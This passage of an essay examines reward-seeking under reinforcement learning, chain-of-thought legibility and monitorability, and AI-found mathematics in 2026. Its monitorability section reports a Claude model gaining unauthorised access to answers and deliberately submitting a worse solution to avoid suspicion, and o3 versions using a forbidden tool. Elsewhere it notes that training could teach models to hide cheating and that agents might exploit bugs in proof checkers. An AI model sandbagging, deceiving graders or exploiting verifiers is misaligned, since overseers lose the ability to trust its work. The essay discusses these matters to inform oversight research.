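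*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The variety needed follows a power law, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies it by roughly the same factor. Real models may not follow such a simple law, but the result suggests that making reward-seeking rare before training may not be enough to stop it.

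### Can human examples prevent it?

Developers could use human examples to start a model off with honest ways of working. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the patterns of thought a model ends up with depend on how strongly training selects for them and on how likely they were beforehand. Examples can change how likely a pattern is beforehand, but not how strongly training selects for it.

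Suppose the odds of reward-seeking start at 1 to 1,000, and each round of training multiplies them by 1.1. Reward-seeking reaches even odds after log(1,000)/log(1.1) ≈ 72 rounds. If good examples first make it a thousand times rarer, it takes about 145 rounds, twice as long. Under steady selection, then, the examples delay reward-seeking but don't prevent it.

Examples could still prevent reward-seeking in two situations. First, they might make it so rare that it never appears in the model's answers during training. Second, honest work might earn just as much reward as cheating. Training would then not favour cheating, and whichever approach was more common at the start would be reinforced more often. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores effects of this kind under the name "rich-get-richer dynamics". Examples could have a lasting effect this way, but only if the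 grader were good enough that cheating earned no more than honest work.

Human text doesn't automatically protect a model from reward hacking, either. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which reports preliminary experiments by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, found that training on documents that merely discussed reward hacking could increase or decrease how often a model did it. None of these studies compares two models that differ only in whether they learned from human solutions first, so the argument that examples only delay reward-seeking is still mostly theoretical. A DeepSeek experiment on the language a model reasons in offers some indirect evidence.

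### Mixed languages

R1-Zero often switched between languages within a single chain of thought. Guo and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the base model's pretraining text was in Chinese and English. A reward for the final answer does not penalize switching between them.

To reduce language mixing in R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the intended language. The company tested this reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for about 5,000 steps, with and without it. The model gradually mixed languages more without the reward but stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward.

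The 7-billion-parameter model had learned from R1's readable examples before the experiment began, and it still drifted into mixing languages when reward depended only on answers. The examples delayed the mixing, but preventing it required a continuing reward. AlphaStar and Diplodocus similarly needed a human reference throughout training. Cheating may differ, because mixing languages doesn't lower a model's score when only answers are rewarded, whereas cheating can raise it. If anything, examples alone would then be a weaker defence against cheating.

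The experiment used a small model that had already learned to write readably, so it doesn't show how much the language reward would have reduced R1-Zero's performance. It also tested only one aspect of readability, since a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still make no sense to a reader.

ARC Prize found almost no incoherence in R1-Zero's answers to its puzzles, but notes that the puzzles resemble the mathematics and programming the model had practised. DeepSeek's description covered a wider range of use, so both accounts could be right. ARC Prize also concludes that this kind of training can create "its own internal domain specific language", a specialised notation made from ordinary tokens. It sees this as a strength, since human languages also let people reuse ideas from one field in another. But if a model's notation became different enough from any human language, people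 would have to learn it before they could check the work.

### Legible, complete and faithful

Researchers have since measured several properties that people tend to lump together as readability.

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Legibility | Whether a person can follow the text |
| Coverage | Whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output |
| Transfer utility | Whether a weaker model can finish the task from part of the text |
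| Faithfulness | Whether the model's answer really depends on the text |

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind defined legibility and coverage and wrote a prompt that lets any capable language model score them. They checked the scoring by deliberately damaging chains of thought.

Legibility varies widely between developers. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters before giving coherent final answers. R1 did this despite its readable starting examples and its language reward. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible, although Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably make reasoning illegible, but the comparison doesn't show which of Anthropic's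 choices made the difference.

The reasoning of stronger models may be harder for weaker ones to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 85,000 chains of thought from 12 reasoning models and had weaker models try to finish the tasks from incomplete versions. Chains of thought from the highest-performing models and from the most efficient ones had the lowest transfer utility, meaning they helped the weaker models least. One innocent explanation is that strong models skip steps a beginner would need, as experts do when making notes for themselves. Even so, the result matters for oversight, because transfer utility also helped predict how well weak models could check step-by-step work in mathematics and logic, though it was less informative for reasoning based on facts.

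Reinforcement learning looks better when reasoning is judged on faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models for whether the answer depended on each written step (necessity) and whether that step alone was enough to recover the answer (sufficiency). A model that reasons in sequence should have high necessity and low sufficiency. OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning, had a necessity of 74–88% and a sufficiency of at most 2% on five of six tasks. On medical questions, its necessity was only 24%. R1's steps were necessary 91–93% of the time in grade-school mathematics, but only 40% in judging whether a film review was positive. Most general-purpose models gave much the same answer regardless of their written steps, so the paper calls their reasoning "decorative".

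These results make sense if models trained with reward learn to use their written working because they can't solve the problems otherwise. But people may still be unable to understand working that is faithful in this sense, since a model's answer could depend just as much on a private notation.

A chain of thought can be legible and faithful and still leave out something that its reader has no way to detect. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

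### Is the text reasoning at all?

Subbarao Kambhampati doubts that the intermediate text should count as reasoning. He has pointed out that an outcome reward goes to dead ends as well as useful steps. Because the reward depends only on the answer, training doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. The text might help by making the right answer more likely to come next, even if it doesn't describe how the model reached that answer. A "wait" in the middle of a solution would then not be evidence of doubt.

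A base model does better when made to start with "Alright", which fits this view. But adding "Wait" by rule made the same model worse, so the text can't work merely by including certain words, regardless of where a developer inserts them. The tests of necessity also show that the contents of many steps affect the result.

If Kambhampati is right, readable reasoning is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because fluent sentences may describe a process the model didn't follow. DeepSeek's cold-start examples, partly rewritten to sound like a person thinking aloud, would make this mismatch harder to notice.

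### Why overseers want readable reasoning

Readable reasoning may help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. When people can't easily judge an action from its result, they may be able to judge it from the reasoning behind it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring chains of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs.

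Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers in a test, then deliberately handed in a worse solution, writing that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who saw only the solution might have noticed nothing unusual. In one of the promise-breaking cases, the late version of o3 wrote "This is explicit deception" before using the forbidden tool. The researchers chose that example by hand, but across their targeted tests, versions of o3 wrote explicitly about graders in 30–32% of cases.

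In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) describe the ability to read a model's reasoning as a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. Models currently reason in human language largely because they learned from human text. Further reinforcement learning could make their reasoning harder to read, and so could new designs that reason without writing anything down.

Human-written chains of thought teach a model how to solve problems, and they also encourage it to write in a way that people can check. If leaving them out is the only way to reach the highest ability, as the narrow claim holds, developers may have to choose between a more capable system and one that people can oversee. A company in a close race might choose the more capable one.

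The narrow claim doesn't necessarily lead to this conflict, though, because a developer can skip worked examples and still reward a model for writing in one language or explaining itself clearly. The broad claim leaves fewer options, because a system that had never learned from human text would have no reason to think in a human language. People would have to teach it to explain itself or build a tool to translate its internal states.

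The non-human ways of reasoning that DeepSeek hopes for may also be hard to follow, because unfamiliar ideas can be difficult even in clear prose. But people can often check an argument they could never have found. A mathematician may need months to understand a surprising proof, but each step follows from earlier ones. In a field such as business strategy, there may be no such small steps to check, and a reader might have to decide whether to trust the conclusion without them.

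### What readability costs

Several experiments suggest that developers can keep reasoning readable without losing much ability. In DeepSeek's test, the language reward did not change performance in mathematics and slightly reduced it in programming. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) changed training so that information relevant to the answer had to pass through the chain of thought instead of going straight from prompt to answer. It tested this on arithmetic with hints, code repair tasks that a model could cheat on, and contest mathematics. This made shortcuts and reward hacking easier to see in the text.

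Training for faithfulness can also improve legibility. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses other models as "listeners" during training. The version trained for faithfulness alone produced the most legible results, scoring 1.5 points higher than the starting model on average. When the listeners were all the same type of model, accuracy suffered little, but faithfulness improved much less. A chain of thought that several different listeners can use is presumably less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

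Developers can also select what a model learns from. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about strange wording in models' chains of thought, one reader asks why OpenAI wouldn't filter out illegible text before training on it. The reader suggests that almost all of o3's transcripts may contain some oddities, so no perfectly clean set could be assembled, and that o3 may have passed some of its habits on to later models. This is speculation, since OpenAI hasn't published the details. DeepSeek avoided the problem by rewriting R1-Zero's solutions, but a clearer chain of thought isn't necessarily a more accurate record of what the model did.

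A reward for using one language affects only the form of the text, but penalising a model whenever it writes about cheating could teach it either to stop cheating or to stop mentioning it, because both would earn the same score. Developers can avoid teaching the model to hide problems by using a monitor to find them and keeping the results out of the reward. The drawback is that they then have to fix the cause of each problem another way, for example by repairing the tests that the model exploited.

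The drawbacks measured so far are small, but most were measured on problems that people can already solve and check. People overseeing a superintelligence would be much weaker reasoners than the system. In the experiment closest to this situation, by Roytburg and colleagues, the best models' chains of thought were among the least useful to weaker models.

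## What machine-found mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics is the most direct test so far of the narrow and broad claims, because AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If learning from human text or human proofs kept a system within what people already know, systems trained on either shouldn't have found these results. How much each result counts as evidence depends on what the system had learned from people and how much of the work people did.

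### AlphaProof's published recipe

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind described AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025. In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) divide the training into three stages.

1. The network learns next-token prediction on hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematical text.
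2. It learns to imitate people's proof steps, using sources such as Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. For each stage of a proof, the network learns to predict the author's next step.
3. It practises by reinforcement learning, with Lean as the verifier.

The third stage needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore fine-tuned its Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements. The translations didn't have to be accurate. If one left out the word "positive" from a problem about positive numbers, the new statement might be false, but AlphaProof could practise disproving it. Training gave priority to statements that AlphaProof had never solved or had solved only sometimes.

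AlphaProof searches for proofs much as AlphaGo Zero searches for moves. Each step subtracts a point, so the network scores an unfinished proof by estimating how many steps remain. A step can split a goal in two, as when proving "A and B" becomes proving A and proving B. If the network estimates 3 more steps for A and 10 for B, the search scores the position at −10 and works on B first, because the harder part determines how long the proof will take.

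For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training during the test. A language model writes variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them, sometimes for days, until it can solve the original.

People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then solved three, including one that only five contestants solved, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a combined score of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

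AlphaProof doesn't meet the narrow claim's condition, because it learned from worked human solutions before it practised. Its result isn't a counterexample to the claim either, since 58 school students scored higher. Chen and Jiang say AlphaProof surpassed earlier systems that had only studied fixed sets of proofs because it learned from its own experience. They say it sometimes finds proofs that differ from the known human ones, but describe its creativity as mainly searching and combining existing knowledge.

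Smaller open systems follow the same order of training. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a prover that learned first from 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then from 258,000 human proof steps, and then by reinforcement learning on about 97,000 machine-translated statements. The prover in *Reap* (2026) also learned from existing Lean proofs before reinforcement learning. These developers evidently find human proofs a convenient start, but that doesn't show that a prover needs them.

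Google DeepMind's later system AlphaProof Nexus has solved long-standing open problems by itself, according to Aarhus University, where one of the system's developers works. The university also says that the strongest current systems for research mathematics typically run on general-purpose language models, such as GPT Pro and Gemini Pro.

### Open problems that turned out to be easy

A problem can stay open because few people have tried it. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and in January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved several. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for its Olympiad team. Another, number 728, was open but minor, and solvable with known methods. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia went through 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It solved four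 by itself and helped find existing solutions to nine more.

Aletheia's work in arithmetic geometry is better evidence of originality. Three mathematicians had introduced constants called eigenweights but calculated them only in simple cases. Aletheia found a general formula by making a new connection between these constants and the representation theory of symmetric groups, a well-developed part of algebra. Chen and Jiang, both mathematicians, count this as a conceptual discovery.

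Neglect can't explain the three larger results of 2026, because experts had worked on those problems for years.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. It implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its predicted value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

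Alpöge posed the question and also helped with the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also builds directly on Mathlib, which represents years of human work. In an earlier attempt in August, Claude was asked to settle the hypothesis but produced a lesser result about the function's zeros, which Anthropic presented as extending the reach of mathematicians' own ideas.

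The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, or more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran checks on all 175,187 files and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after several independently written checkers had accepted it and two tools had confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis.

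The certificate shows that the hypothesis is true, but not whether the proof contains new ideas. There was reason to expect some, since the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. But Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported four days after the release that the proof was too long and too rough for anyone to tell. A shorter version, with 76,000 lines, appeared the following day and should be much easier to study. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that this version passes computer checks.

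A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis independently. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the draft is correct, Claude's proof would be evidence of ability at the level of the best mathematicians rather than beyond it.

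### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", or reach infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, their work adds up to 880,000 hours, or about a century.

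People had been close to a result like this. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem for almost a year, with extensive help from Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. After hearing rumours, they contacted OpenAI and learned that a team there was using a similar approach on a related problem. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their work. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

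In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) asks what should count as an AI discovery when so much human research came first. The central idea may have come from Buckmaster and Alpöge, from OpenAI's staff, or from the agents themselves. If it came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the agents mainly carried out an existing strategy very quickly. Even then, the idea wouldn't be purely human, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had also relied heavily on models.

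On 20 November, the day of the Riemann announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Mathematicians working with models went further than the 10,000 agents had in September, but the models also had more time to improve.

### Elliptic curves of high rank

The human contribution to the records for elliptic curves is much clearer. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. A simple geometric construction can produce new rational points from a few known ones. When a curve has infinitely many rational points, its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach them all. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

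Curves of high rank are hard to find but easy to check. To prove that a curve has rank at least 32, a mathematician only has to list 32 points on it and show by calculation that they are independent.

| Rank at least | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2006 | Noam Elkies |
| 29 | 2024 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 30 and 31 | August 2026 | Alpöge and Ava Howell, with Claude |
| 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

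Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used a fairly simple prompt and a version of Claude that Anthropic hasn't released. Both knew the field well. On 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) announced in a post that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li had taken the record back from them. A group in Sydney has since found another curve of rank at least 32.

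All the new curves come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Elkies found a surface that yields curves of high rank when sliced in the right way. Li estimates that he and others have searched about 10 billion billion curves, and only three are known to have a rank of at least 32. Andrej Dujella, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, calls AI "a real participant in the search" but notes that a person constructed the surface behind the records.

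The search has produced some new mathematics, since Li has found several other surfaces that work as well. But two members of the Sydney group see no sign of a deeper advance. Blair Butler says settling whether ranks have a limit would seem to take a "genuine new idea". Lewis Combes half-expected a new record every week after August, as would have happened if someone had a secret method for producing arbitrarily high ranks, but the records soon stopped.

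### What the results mean for the two claims

All these systems started from models trained on human text. They still produced results that nobody had published, so training on human text doesn't limit a system to what people have already worked out, at least in mathematics. Silver and Sutton said existing human data can't capture new theorems, and these results weaken that argument for the broad claim.

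These results don't refute the broad claim that superintelligence requires self-evolution, because none of these systems is superintelligent. Defenders of the claim can also argue that a system trained without human text would eventually go further. Nobody has built such a system that can do research mathematics, so the two approaches can't yet be compared. AlphaProof generated nearly all the proofs it learned from, but only after pretraining on human text.

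The results are weaker evidence about the narrow claim, which allows pretraining on human text. Developers also trained these systems with reinforcement learning, so we can't conclude from their success that imitation alone would have been enough. To test the narrow claim, we need to know whether the models learned from human-written solutions after pretraining.

AlphaProof learned from human examples, according to its published recipe. The evidence about the general-purpose models is indirect. OpenAI preferred model-written chains of thought in 2024, but that doesn't establish what it trained the model it used in 2026 on. Patel reports that AI companies pay experts for worked examples, so leading models probably learn from some human solutions. That doesn't show how many of those solutions were in mathematics or how much they mattered to Claude's proof.

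If Claude learned from human solutions, its proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be strong evidence against the idea that examples permanently restrict a model (premise 2). If it learned to reason only from its own attempts, this would be an impressive success for self-evolution, but it wouldn't show that human examples would have prevented the proof.

The results also differ in originality. Chen and Jiang distinguish three kinds of mathematical creativity: new examples, new methods and, at the highest level, new concepts that can open up a whole field. The elliptic curves are new examples. The Riemann proof may well contain new methods, but mathematicians can't tell until they understand it. A system could solve many famous problems and still contribute few new concepts. Proponents of self-evolution, however, expect the greatest benefit from ideas that people wouldn't have had.

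Mathematics also has an unusually exact verifier. Nobody could have refereed 250,000 pages in a day, but computers could check every step. However, Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this without being told to, but wrote a new checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and the Lean community used it on the Riemann proof. Most fields have no comparable way to check an answer, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of how far the same training would go in history or medicine.

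Mastery of mathematics alone would not be superintelligence either. Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.
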